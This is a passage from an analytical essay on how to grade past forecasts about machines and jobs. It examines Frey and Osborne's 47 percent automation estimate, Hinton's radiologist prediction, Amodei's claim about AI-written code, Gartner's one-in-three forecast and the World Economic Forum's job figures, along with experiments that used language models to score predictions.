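A hit rate also depends on how hard the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, and explains that Caplan mostly bets against other people's wild forecasts. Arb tried to correct for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend pointed to it). Among predictions rated 4 or 5, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17, a much clearer gap between Heinlein and the others than in the overall rates. But the raters had to guess in 2022 what had seemed obvious in 1964, and things that happened tend to look obvious afterwards. It is safer to compare a forecast with others from the same time, as with the Bureau of Labor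 Statistics projections and the Oxford probabilities.

The confidence a scorer infers from a book's tone can change the verdict on its forecasts. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a set of forecasts for the year 2000, and a later study found about 45 percent of them accurate. Muehlhauser (2017) read the pair as 90 to 95 percent confident and therefore, Karnofsky reports, as grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replied that writers of that period rarely expressed uncertainty, and that 45 percent on interesting questions is respectable. With that hit rate, Kahn and Wiener's average Brier score would be 0.45 at a confidence of 0.9, far worse than a coin toss, and 0.27 at a confidence of 0.6, about as good as one.

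Arb's most useful safeguard was to publish every score and offer $5 for each one that a critic persuaded it to change. For example, after a reader objected to Arb crediting Heinlein with foreseeing an electronic brain that controls all air traffic across a continent, Arb moved the prediction to "ambiguous". Scores still depend on the graders' judgement, but the bounty lets people who disagree improve the record.

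### Language models as graders

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, which is too long to repeat for every pundit interviewed about robots. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage tried to do part of the work with language models. Spicer gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both now old models, a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already graded, and asked them to extract the predictions about technology and score them.

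In a typical run, the model found 15 predictions, which covered 10 of Arb's 14. Two of the missing four were about birth rates, and Spicer suspects that the model did not classify them as technological. The model had probably merged the other two, about space, with similar predictions. It gave the same score as Arb for seven of the ten matches, but with so few cases the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is evidence that a model can be made to imitate one team of graders, but not that the team was right.

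Like people, the models had trouble deciding what counts as one prediction. In repeated runs on the same article, GPT-4o extracted between 6 and 17 predictions, and o1 between 12 and 17. A person should therefore settle the list of predictions before a model scores them. Running the model several times and publishing the spread would cost almost nothing.

Models might be more useful for interpreting claims than for grading them. People deciding in 2027 how confident Lee's "probably" sounded will be unable to forget what happened to employment. A model whose training ended in 2024 could estimate this without hindsight about the last three years of the forecast, though its training data would still cover employment up to 2024. Spicer did not test this. The model's estimate would also need checking against people's, since there is no reason to assume that it would match how a television audience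 understands "probably".

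## Whether "at risk" was a forecast, and for what date

Frey and Osborne gave every occupation a probability, so a grader does not have to interpret a word like "probably". The grader still needs to know what event each probability refers to and by what date, and people have disagreed about both since 2013. Critics read the 47 percent as a forecast that nearly half of American jobs would disappear. In 2018 Osborne and Frey replied that their study "wasn't even a prediction". Their 2013 paper supports both readings, at one point in consecutive sentences.

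### The wording of 2013

These are the passages from Frey and Osborne that matter most. "Computer capital" is their term for machines and software.

| Part of the paper | Wording | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated" | Forecast |
| Start of the results | "we make no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition" | Not a forecast |
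| Definition of high risk | "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two" | Capability, loosely dated |
| The next sentence | High-probability occupations are "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon" | Forecast |
| Limitations | "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated" | Not a forecast |
| Conclusions | Jobs at risk "could be automated relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two" | Capability, loosely dated |

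Frey and Osborne gave reasons for their explicit disclaimers. Employers might find workers cheaper than machines, and regulators or public opposition might hold a technology back. Progress is also hard to predict, and they cited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. They also counted only jobs that existed in 2010, not any that employers might create later. For these reasons, the 47 percent should not be quoted as a forecast of total employment.

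The forecasting language in the paper seems deliberate, though. In the results, Frey and Osborne found that most transport and logistics workers, most office support staff, and production workers were likely to be replaced in a first wave of automation. In the conclusions they called the same three groups "at risk", so they seem to have used that phrase to mean "likely to be replaced". In the limitations they wrote that wages and the price of machines would affect "the timeline of our predictions", which is hard to reconcile with their 2018 statement that the study gave no timeline.

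Taken together, the paper makes three claims about the future:

- Machines will become able to do the jobs in the high-risk group, perhaps within a decade or two.
- Employers will replace most workers in transport, office support and production relatively soon.
- Jobs that depend on creativity, social intelligence or difficult handling of objects are unlikely to go to machines in the next decade or two.

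The 2018 denial is right that "The Future of Employment" does not claim employment will fall by 47 percent, but it goes too far in saying that the study made no prediction at all.

### What readers made of it

Frey and Osborne's estimate spread quickly, partly through their own efforts. In 2015 they worked with the BBC on an online tool, "Will a robot take your job?", which received 1.3 million views on its first day. The University of Oxford's *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, a submission to Britain's national assessment of research, describes the tool and the official uses of the study. The university credited the study with giving policymakers "quantitative, actionable information".

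Officials who used the Oxford study mostly kept the word "risk" or something like it. The Bank of England's chief economist spoke in 2015 of up to 15 million British and 80 million American jobs at risk. The World Bank estimated that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries were susceptible, and added that low wages and slow adoption would soften the effect. President Obama's economic advisers matched the study's probabilities to wages. They found that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour faced pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying over $40, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Preparing societies for the future of work* (2026).

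The advisers then argued that the country needed more training so that displaced workers could move quickly into new jobs. That argument works only if displacement is coming soon enough for today's training to help. An undated estimate can show which workers would need the training, but not whether to pay for it now or in 2040. The university's use of the word "actionable" is therefore hard to reconcile with the defence that the study had nothing to do with timing.

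The larger changes came in the paraphrases. ITIF, the think tank that declared the forecast a failure in 2022, wrote that Frey and Osborne had estimated that technology would "likely" eliminate 47 percent of jobs over 20 years. It also put "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed" in quotation marks, although Frey and Osborne's phrase was "high risk". In an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel first described a study that put 47 percent of jobs at risk of automation between 2010 and 2030, then a few pages later referred to its forecast of a 47 percent decline in the number of jobs. His figures on how rarely occupations shrink that fast are still useful, but they test what the public believed rather than what Frey and Osborne wrote.

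Coelli and Borland were more careful. In a 2019 article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, they reminded readers that Frey and Osborne had claimed only that replacing the workers would become technically feasible. They said that testing whether the forecast came true would have been "a big ask". But they gave the claim a deadline of "ten or so years", leaving out the second of the two decades in the original.

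How the public understood the claim matters for judging how well it was communicated, but accuracy is a separate question. Two researchers who help build a tool called "Will a robot take your job?" should expect people to look to it for an answer about their own jobs. But if a weather service announces a 30 percent chance of rain, a newspaper prints "Rain tomorrow", and the day is dry, the newspaper was wrong, even if the weather service approved the headline.

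### How the authors described it later

In 2018 Osborne and Frey defended the missing timeline by citing Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer. Simon predicted in 1960 that computers would take over routine work, without saying when, and studies later showed that routine jobs had declined since 1980. His forecast identified the right jobs, but it also shows the limits of undated forecasts, since a clerk who was 45 when he made it would have been 65 in 1980.

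They also compared their figure with farming. In 1900 more than 40 percent of American workers were in agriculture, and by 2018 fewer than 2 percent were. An observer in 1900 who estimated that machines threatened 40 percent of jobs would eventually have been right. But the decline took 118 years, with the share halving about every 27 years on average. The comparison makes 47 percent look reasonable over a century, but gives little support for it over "a decade or two".

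In the same article they wrote that their algorithm had been "proven right" about waiters when the restaurant chain Eatsa opened, which implies that the study had made a prediction. The University of Oxford later made a weaker claim in its submission, that ordering tablets in American restaurants had "somewhat borne out" the result. In 2026 Frey told a committee of British MPs that he was happy to use a self-service checkout but did not want to have dinner with his wife in a "giant vending machine".

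Seven years after the paper came out, Frey called its estimate "the most methodologically solid prediction out there" in an interview with the New Statesman, a British magazine. He also distinguished jobs at higher risk of automation from jobs that will be automated, because whether a job is automated depends on employers, politics and much else.

#### The reappraisal of 2023

After ChatGPT's release, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated the "near-term scope of automation". They could have done so only if their estimate covered the near term, so the question undercuts their 2018 claim that they had said nothing about pace.

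Frey and Osborne concluded that AI had advanced further than they expected but that the old bottlenecks to automation remained. In 2013 they had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk. They now accepted that machines could handle many social tasks carried out online, and creative tasks that recombine existing ideas. They still expected AI to help novices compete with experienced workers more than to replace either. They compared this to Uber, whose drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets. In a study that Frey co-wrote, Uber's arrival in a city reduced drivers' hourly earnings by 10 percent without reducing the number of jobs.

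They also declined to publish a new headline figure, according to Meyer's *Generative AI is not yet an automation technology* (2023). That is defensible, but it leaves less to grade, and their remaining forecasts have no dates. They expected many occupations without face-to-face contact, such as telemarketers, travel agents and call centre operators, to "vanish". They also expected the 2013 bottlenecks to last for the foreseeable future "in the absence of major breakthroughs".

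The forecast about bottlenecks fails the clairvoyance test because it doesn't define a major breakthrough. Frey and Osborne thought in 2023 that language models might already be close to the limit of what they could do. The best score on OpenAI's GDPval test has nearly doubled since autumn 2025, which is strong evidence against a nearby limit. But Frey and Osborne could answer that newer training methods were the breakthrough they had allowed for, and their text gives no way to check.

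#### From "relatively soon" to "in principle"

A month after the reappraisal appeared online, Frey and Osborne (2023) described their old result in *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* as an estimate that 47 percent of American jobs "could be automated in principle". They left out the original time frame of a decade or two.

Frey and Osborne's employers have been no more consistent. In 2023 both the Oxford Martin School, where they had done the research, and the Oxford Internet Institute, where Frey works, said the pair had "predicted" ten years earlier that almost half of jobs were at risk. In November 2026 the Oxford Martin School wrote that the estimate had concerned technological capabilities and was not a prediction of how many jobs would disappear or when. The statements are strictly compatible, because someone can predict a risk without predicting a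 loss, but the later one is hard to reconcile with the paper's phrase "relatively soon".

On the Super Data Science Podcast's *AI, Automation and the Future of Work* (2025), Frey said that he and Osborne had been trying to update economists' ideas about which work belongs to people and which to computers, and had not expected a media storm. That was probably their motive, but a grader has to work from what they published, since readers in 2013 had nothing else.

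### What could have counted against the estimate

If millions of truck drivers were still at work in 2033, that would not show that Frey and Osborne were wrong in 2013 to put them at high risk, because the two had set aside wages, regulation and employers' decisions. Waiting until 2040 would not settle the question either, because they called the number of years "unspecified".

The sceptic might then test machines on everything truck drivers do and find that they fail at some of it. The reappraisal also answers this objection, using the example of lamplighters. Anyone who had counted a lamplighter's tasks would have concluded that the job was safe, but engineers made climbing lampposts unnecessary rather than building robots to do it. Frey repeated the argument to MPs in July 2026, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*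 (2026). He said that when studies find that machines can do 75 percent of a job, one should ask whether anybody needs the other 25 percent.

The lamplighter argument is historically sound, but without a date, an employment test or a task test, nothing could show a high probability to be wrong. Under the 2013 paper's rule, only computerisation itself can settle the question, so a forecast either stays open or is settled by computerisation, which counts in favour of a probability of 0.99 and against one of 0.01. A forecaster who gave every occupation a probability of 1 could therefore never be marked wrong.

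#### Two defences of an undated estimate

One defence is that the estimate describes the technology of 2013 and so needs no deadline, but on that reading it was already far too high when it was published. No company could have replaced its taxi drivers with driverless cars in 2013. Osborne and Frey came close to this defence in 2018 when they wrote that 47 percent of jobs "are automatable", and the labellers' question fits it too, because it asked about state-of-the-art equipment. If the estimate was instead about equipment that engineers had yet to build, it was a forecast.

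A better defence is that the estimate was conditional. An engineer can report that 47 percent of a city's buildings would collapse in a strong earthquake without predicting an earthquake. Frey and Osborne's introduction similarly refers to the jobs at risk "should these technologies materialise". The fair test is then whether people still have to do the work where the technology has arrived.

Driverless taxis allow such a test. They have carried paying passengers successfully, which supports the estimate for the driving itself. Another witness at the July hearing expected the operators to need call centres, control rooms, and depots for cleaning and maintenance. Taxi drivers do some of that work too, so a grader would have to count how many people a driverless fleet employs per car. A conditional forecast still makes a real claim under this defence, but testing it would take a similar count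 for most of the high-risk occupations.

#### The order of the waves

A forecast of the order in which jobs will be automated can prove wrong even if it gives no dates. Frey and Osborne left creative and social work out of their first wave of automation and expected it to follow much later. In July 2026 Frey told MPs that AI was having little effect on the labour market so far, except in pockets such as translation and coding. He expected outright automation, "likely in transportation and logistics", only "further down the line".

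This is close to the reverse of the 2013 order. In the Oxford estimates, translators had a 0.38 probability of automation, and software engineers were in the low-risk group. The decline in clerical employment that Levanon measured fits the first wave, so the order has failed only in part. Affecting an occupation is also a smaller change than replacing most of its workers.

Frey and Osborne's model gave software engineers a low probability of automation, but elsewhere in the 2013 paper they wrote that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable". Whether they seem to have foreseen the automation of software work therefore depends on which of the two a grader cites. A grader should record both, and give more weight to the probability because the 47 percent estimate depends on it.

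### The possible closing dates

"Perhaps a decade or two" gives a different deadline depending on where the count begins.

| Starting point | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, the year of the employment figures | 2020 | 2030 |
| September 2013, the working paper | September 2023 | September 2033 |
| 2017, the journal version | 2027 | 2037 |

Handel used the period from 2010 to 2030. ITIF counted from 2013 and noted in 2022 that 11 years remained, which puts the end date at 2033. The New Statesman wrote "by the 2030s", which could mean 2030 or 2033.

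September 2013 is the best starting point, because Frey and Osborne wrote of the "next" decade or two in a paper dated the 17th of that month. The 2010 figures determine whose jobs count, not when the forecast begins. The journal version, published four years later, contained only minor changes, so it should not extend the deadline. The forecast should be judged in September 2033, because a critic cannot call it a failure before the second decade ends. The same date should apply to the jobs they called safe, since judging those after ten years would give that part of the forecast half as long to fail.

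The ten-year date has passed, and Frey and Osborne's 2023 reappraisal shows why the longer window matters to them. They wrote that companies had so far used autonomous vehicles mainly in structured places such as harbours, mines and warehouses. In 2013 they had called forklifts "imminently automatable", but in 2023 they wrote only that forklift drivers seemed "likely to be automated away". If the window was ten years, the claim that employers would soon replace most transport workers had failed by their own account.

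#### Checking progress before the deadline

A grader can still ask how much should have happened by now. Suppose an occupation has a 0.7 probability of becoming automatable within 20 years, and the chance is the same every year. The probability that it has become automatable after *t* years is

1 − 0.3^(*t*/20)

If progress is steady over 20 years, an occupation with a 0.7 probability of becoming automatable has a 0.55 probability of reaching that point by December 2026, 13¼ years after the forecast. For an occupation with a probability of 0.9, the figure is 0.78. Machines should therefore be able to do the whole job in more than half of the high-risk occupations by then. Frey and Osborne never said progress would be steady, and rapid progress late in the period would give lower figures for 2026. The calculation can show whether the forecast is behind a steady pace, but not that it has failed.

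Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, as Frey and Osborne expected. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and if prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent.

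The figures for ability and cost lead to opposite interim grades. If "at risk" means that machines can do most of the work under favourable conditions, the estimate for physical jobs looks fairly good. If it means that employers will replace the workers by 2033, robot prices would have to fall far faster than they have for the estimate to hold. Frey and Osborne said they had not accounted for the price of machines, so the cost figure counts against their "likely to be substituted" sentence, not against the 47 percent.

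### Grading a claim when its meaning is in dispute

A grader should grade each speaker's own sentence. The 47 percent has produced at least three claims, with different authors:

- Frey and Osborne claimed that machines would become able to do the jobs.
- Handel described a forecast that total employment would fall by 47 percent.
- Thousands of headline writers claimed that the jobs would go.

The headline claim is far off track, and the people who wrote the headlines are responsible for the error. ITIF was right that jobs had not disappeared, but it misattributed the forecast that this refuted.

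No one should change a claim after seeing how events turn out. When Frey and Osborne rewrote "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two" as "in principle", they made a new and weaker claim. A grader can date that claim from October 2023, but should grade the 2013 claim as it was originally worded. Critics also should not turn "could" into "will" because "will" is easier to refute. If the original wording supports two readings, as it does here, the grader should publish a grade for each, including the one that Frey and Osborne now reject.

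The grader also needs a verdict for forecasts whose deadline has not arrived. ITIF announced its result nine years into the twenty-year period, and Osborne and Frey announced theirs about waiters after less than five. Both forecasts should have been graded "not yet due", with the deadline and whatever the interim evidence suggests.

A verdict of "not yet due" needs a date, because without one it means no more than "it will still happen eventually". The 2013 claim about capability can be marked "not yet due" until September 2033, when somebody has to grade it. The claim that 47 percent of jobs could be automated "in principle" has no closing date, so the right verdict is "undecidable".

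## How the three methods grade other predictions that have come due

Frey and Osborne's claim about what machines can do comes due in 2033, so nobody can give it a final grade yet. Four other well-known predictions about machines and work have already come due. Geoffrey Hinton made one about radiologists, Dario Amodei one about programming, the research firm Gartner one about a third of all jobs, and the World Economic Forum one about 85 million jobs lost and 97 million gained. People have retold all four in words that would change the grade, so a grader has to check the original recording or document.

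### Hinton on radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. In November 2016 Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". According to the transcription in *Is the Singularity Near?*, a page on a website about MRI, he called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists", because it would get far more experience. He added that it might take ten years, so the two deadlines were November 2021 and November 2026.

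The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's forecast from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to forecast that software would take over the reading of scans, but his advice also depended on medical law, how many scans hospitals would order, and what radiologists do besides reading scans.

"Do better than radiologists" could refer to the whole job or only to reading scans. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His 2016 wording supports the narrower reading, since seeing millions of images would not teach a program to discuss treatment with a patient.

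A year later Hinton judged his prediction more harshly. In Big Technology's interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called it "a bad prediction" and remembered having said that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". That is a stronger claim than his 2016 sentence, which was about capability rather than adoption. Software can be better than radiologists while they go on reading every scan. A grader should hold Hinton to the 2016 sentence, even though the 2026 version is easier to mark wrong.

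#### Can software read scans better?

Within a year of the prediction, AI could outperform radiologists on some narrow questions. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. American regulators have since cleared over 700 radiology models. But most look for a single finding in a single type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to get through an ordinary day. Models can also lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at hospitals that didn't supply their training images, according to Slashdot's summary of Mousa's figures, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*.

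Hospital executives have made bolder claims in 2026. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece that disputes the idea. David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, said that AI reads the scan correctly 99.97 percent of the time in low-risk patients with an essentially negative scan, according to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post by a company that sells software to radiologists. But a program that called every scan normal would score about as well on a group of essentially negative scans, and the hard part is deciding which scans belong in that group.

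Hinton's five-year forecast failed, since software in 2021 beat radiologists only on particular findings. A fair test of the ten-year forecast would give software and radiologists the same ordinary week of scans, from hospitals whose images the developers had never used. The results that people usually quote come from much narrower tests, so until somebody runs a fair one, the right verdict on the ten-year forecast is "undecidable". One commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* proposed a different test, that by November 2026 radiologists should be completely replaceable apart from legal requirements. Hinton's forecast would fail that test, but the test covers the whole job, and his words can be read more narrowly.

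#### What happened to radiologists

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune's Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years (*A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology posts, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Hospitals ignored the advice to stop training radiologists, and Gans reports that American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before.

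Some of the evidence people cite against Hinton concerns a different occupation. In the commentary *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones and a co-author (2026) point out that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than expected for its size. Technologists operate the scanners, so a shortage of them suggests that demand for scans is high, but it does not show whether doctors are needed to read the results.

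Grading by employment requires estimating how many radiologists there would have been without AI. The unfilled posts help with this estimate, because if hospitals cannot fill the jobs they advertise, the number of trained radiologists limits employment, and AI cannot have removed many positions. AI may have kept the shortage from getting worse.

Hinton now gives two reasons for his mistake. He had based his idea of the profession on a former student who only read scans and never talked to patients, and he had not expected cheaper reading to lead to more scans. Both effects can be roughly estimated using the Slashdot summary's figure that radiologists spend 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If software halved that time, each scan would need 18 percent less of a radiologist's time, and hospitals would need as many radiologists as before if they did 22 percent more scans (1 ÷ 0.82).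 If software did all the reading, they would have to do 56 percent more (1 ÷ 0.64). Both figures assume that the rest of a radiologist's work grows in line with the number of scans.

Software hasn't saved nearly that much time yet. Only about half of American radiologists use AI, and those interviewed for CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* use it to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and help summarise reports. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says detection tools can even slow radiologists down, because somebody has to check which of the flagged spots are real (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

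Gans argues that the survival of radiologists should make people more confident about other jobs, because radiologists looked more exposed than almost anyone. That inference is weak because the law protects radiologists from software. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. The essay *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* lists a random sample of ten radiology AI products, none of which a patient may legally use without a professional. Translators and call centre workers have no comparable protection. Hinton expects AI to replace call centre staff, because better service will not make customers call much more often.

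### Amodei on code

In March 2025 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in Washington that "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that he thought it would arrive in three to six months (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code". The first claim was due by September 2025 and the second by March 2026.

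The first claim has a number and a short window but leaves unclear whose code he meant. He introduced it with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own engineers, but "the code" without qualification most naturally means code in general.

He also did not say what counts as written. Suppose a team adds 10,000 lines to its product in a week, of which AI wrote 6,000. The team also asks AI for 30,000 lines of small scripts, runs each script once and deletes it. AI wrote 60 percent of the code that the team kept and 90 percent of all the code it produced. A third count might exclude lines that an engineer had to rewrite. Outsiders can't choose between these counts for a private company, because only the company has the records.

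#### Three verdicts on the 90 percent

In October 2025, a month after the longer deadline, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research graded the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Redwood took the charitable reading, that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. News stories had reported him as saying that AI already wrote 90 percent of the company's code. Redwood thought this was a reasonable summary of what he had told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, but did not believe the figure was true.

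Fortune (2026) graded the forecast more favorably in January. It judged the forecast largely true of Anthropic, where Claude had written almost all of a new tool called Claude Cowork, but not of code overall. Most other businesses were using AI to write about 20 to 40 percent of their code. One new product is limited evidence about a whole company, since engineers may rely on AI much less when they change old software. The verdict also came four months after the deadline, when AI's share of code had probably been lower because it was rising quickly.

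Fortune had also changed the forecast, reporting that Amodei predicted AI would write "up to 90%" of code within six to nine months. He had said three to six months, and he had not said "up to". Adding "up to" would make the forecast true even if AI wrote only 20 percent of code.

For code in general, the first claim was false. At Anthropic, it was probably false in September 2025 and may have come true within months. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the forecast was right about the direction and, for those companies, close on the date. The second claim, "essentially all", was also false for code in general, because the 20 to 40 percent that Fortune reported would have had to more than double in two months. But Amodei said only that this "may" happen, so a single failure is little evidence against his claim.

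The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later asked Amodei what had surprised him over the previous three years. Amodei answered that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is modest for a forecast about the next decade, but it is several times longer than the whole window of his forecast about code.

#### Programmers' jobs

In the same answer, Amodei said that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure, and that as long as they did, AI would make them more productive. He expected AI to take over these tasks "eventually". He did not forecast the number of programmers, so someone who points out that companies still employ them is answering a claim he did not make.

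The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to how many programmers an employer needs. If a programmer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, software that writes 90 percent of it saves her at most nine hours, or 22.5 percent of the week, minus the time she spends checking the result. The usual statistics also could not have detected an effect by the deadline, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its detailed occupational counts once a year, and each one combines survey answers from three years.

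Amodei warned later in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. That claim is about employment and is not due until 2030.

### Gartner on one job in three

On 6 October 2014 Peter Sondergaard, head of research at the technology advisory firm Gartner, told more than 8,500 technology executives in Florida that by 2025 "one in three jobs will be converted to software, robots and smart machines". The sentence appears in *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025* (Barajas, 2014), a report for the American broadcaster PBS, and in a Computerworld article, which said Gartner was being provocative, as it usually is at the start of its conference.

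"Converted" could mean that the job disappears, or that the worker stays and runs the machine. Both reports used the first meaning, PBS with "take over" in its headline and Computerworld with "replacing a third of all workers". Gartner's own documents are evidence against that reading. Gartner (2014) issued a press release about the speech on the same day and left the sentence out. The next day Gartner (2014) released its top ten predictions, which said that smart machines "will not replace labor".

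In February 2015 Sondergaard said there was "a high likelihood" that a third of knowledge-worker jobs would disappear by 2025, according to Silicon Republic's *The Interview* (2015). This was clearer than his earlier wording about what would happen to the jobs, but it covered only knowledge workers. If they hold, say, 40 percent of all jobs, a third of theirs is about 13 percent of the total. His forecast four months earlier, a third of all jobs, was about two and a half times as large.

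In December 2017 Gartner (2017) predicted that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated by 2020. The rival analysts at Horses for Sources called this a complete reversal. The two forecasts can be consistent if the first is read as gross displacement, because the second is about net change. But Gartner did not present the first forecast that way in 2014, when Sondergaard's next sentence was that new digital businesses "require less labor".

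#### Grading "one in three"

The sentence was far off as a forecast of net employment. The United States had about 150 million jobs in 2014. Losing a third of them without replacement would have left about 100 million, but there were 170 million in 2024.

The gross reading probably failed too, although no statistical office collects the data needed to check it. In 2020 the World Economic Forum asked large employers what share of their workforce was in roles they were phasing out, and they expected that share to fall by 6.4 percentage points in five years. At that pace it would take 26 years to remove a third of all jobs. Executives can be wrong about their own plans, but their estimate would have to be far too low for Gartner to be right.

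The result of grading by tasks depends on the grader's cut-off. In 2023 employers told the forum that machines performed 34 percent of business tasks. That is almost exactly one in three, but it should not count as evidence that the forecast came true two years early. The forecast was about jobs, and machines were already doing a large share of business tasks in 2014. As with Kurzweil's disappearing computers, a reading that was already largely true on the day of the speech should not be graded as a forecast.

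Grading by occupations needs a list of vulnerable jobs, and the sentence has none. Elsewhere in the speech, Sondergaard said that financial analysts and jobs in medical diagnostics and data analytics would be "impacted", which almost any change would satisfy. The list of predictions is more specific about groceries. It describes robots and drones "eliminating the need for grocery clerks and delivery drivers", but gives no date. In 2025, employers told the forum they expected delivery drivers to be among the jobs that would grow most by 2030.

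The grade for a better-specified forecast from the same week depends on the baseline. Gartner's release about the speech predicted that by 2018 digital businesses would need 50 percent fewer business process workers, meaning people in routine administration. In the list published a day later, the 50 percent is a comparison "with traditional models". The first version sounds like a fall over time, and clerical employment never fell that fast; the OECD found a drop of 13.5 percent between 2012 and 2019. The second compares two kinds of company in the same year, so nobody can grade it without knowing which companies Gartner counted as digital.

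Gartner attached an earlier milestone, called a "near-term flag", to each of its ten predictions, which is good practice. The flag for the prediction about business process workers was that half of digital transformation projects would be "unmanageable" by the end of 2016 for lack of management skills. Even if that had come true, it would not have shown how many workers companies needed. The one-in-three forecast was not among the ten predictions and had no milestone.

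### The World Economic Forum on 85 and 97 million jobs

The World Economic Forum surveys large employers every two or three years about their plans. Chapter 2 of its 2020 report, *Forecasts for Labour Market Evolution in 2020-2025*, estimated that 85 million jobs "may be displaced" by 2025 as machines took over more of the work, and that 97 million new roles "may emerge", across 15 industries and 26 economies.

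Within days, the forum stated the prediction more firmly in its own publicity. A summary article, World Economic Forum's *COVID-19 accelerated the future of jobs* (2020), describes the jobs that "will be displaced" and the ones that "will be added". Both versions have the forum's name on them, but the report is the better one to grade because it contains the method.

#### Where the numbers came from

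Nearly 300 companies with 8 million employees answered the survey, according to *The labour market is harnessing the power of technology*, an article in the magazine of the Russian petrochemical company SIBUR. They expected roles that were becoming redundant to shrink from 15.4 to 9 percent of their workforce by 2025, and emerging roles to grow from 7.8 to 13.5 percent. The forum extrapolated its headline figure from those shares. For 8 million employees, a fall of 6.4 percentage points is about 512,000 jobs, so the headline figure is more than 160 times the loss the companies expected.

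The share of redundant roles falls by 6.4 percentage points, while the share of emerging roles rises by 5.7. If the workforce stayed the same size, 85 million jobs lost would correspond to only about 76 million gained, a net loss of 9 million. The forum announced a net gain of 12 million, so its result must depend on something besides these shares, such as growth in the total number of jobs.

#### Counting gross flows

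Some statistics do record gross flows of jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses employers' tax records to add up the jobs lost at every private workplace that shrinks or closes, and the total is usually more than seven million a quarter. Over five years that comes to around 140 million in the US alone, though many of those jobs are seasonal or come back when the workplace grows again. The forum's 85 million, spread over 26 economies, would be hard to distinguish from this ordinary turnover. Like the other official counts, these records don't show why the jobs were lost.

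The net figure is easy to check but almost useless as a test of the forecast. The forum published it in October 2020, when the pandemic had closed workplaces all over the world. American payrolls alone grew by roughly 15 million between then and March 2024, more than the net gain the forum forecast for all 26 economies. That recovery would have happened whether or not machines had displaced anyone.

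The 2023 edition forecast 83 million jobs lost and 69 million created by 2027. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecast 92 million displaced and 170 million created by 2030. It combines employers' answers with employment data from the International Labour Organization, but its jobs chapter does not count how many of the 85 million losses and 97 million new jobs forecast in 2020 occurred. Each edition covers a different set of workers, so nobody can check one against the next. NZ Herald compared the 2020 forecast with the previous one, of 75 million lost and 133 million created, but that comparison shows only how employers' expectations changed.

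#### The forecast that the forum did check

In another, less noticed forecast from the 2020 report, employers expected machines to do 47 percent of business tasks by 2025, close to an even split with people. The World Economic Forum asked about this again and reported the disappointing answer in *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023).

| | Done by machines | Done by people | Done by both |
|---|---|---|---|
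| 2020 survey | 33% | 67% | n/a |
| Forecast in 2020 for 2025 | 47% | 53% | n/a |
| 2023 survey | 34% | 66% | n/a |
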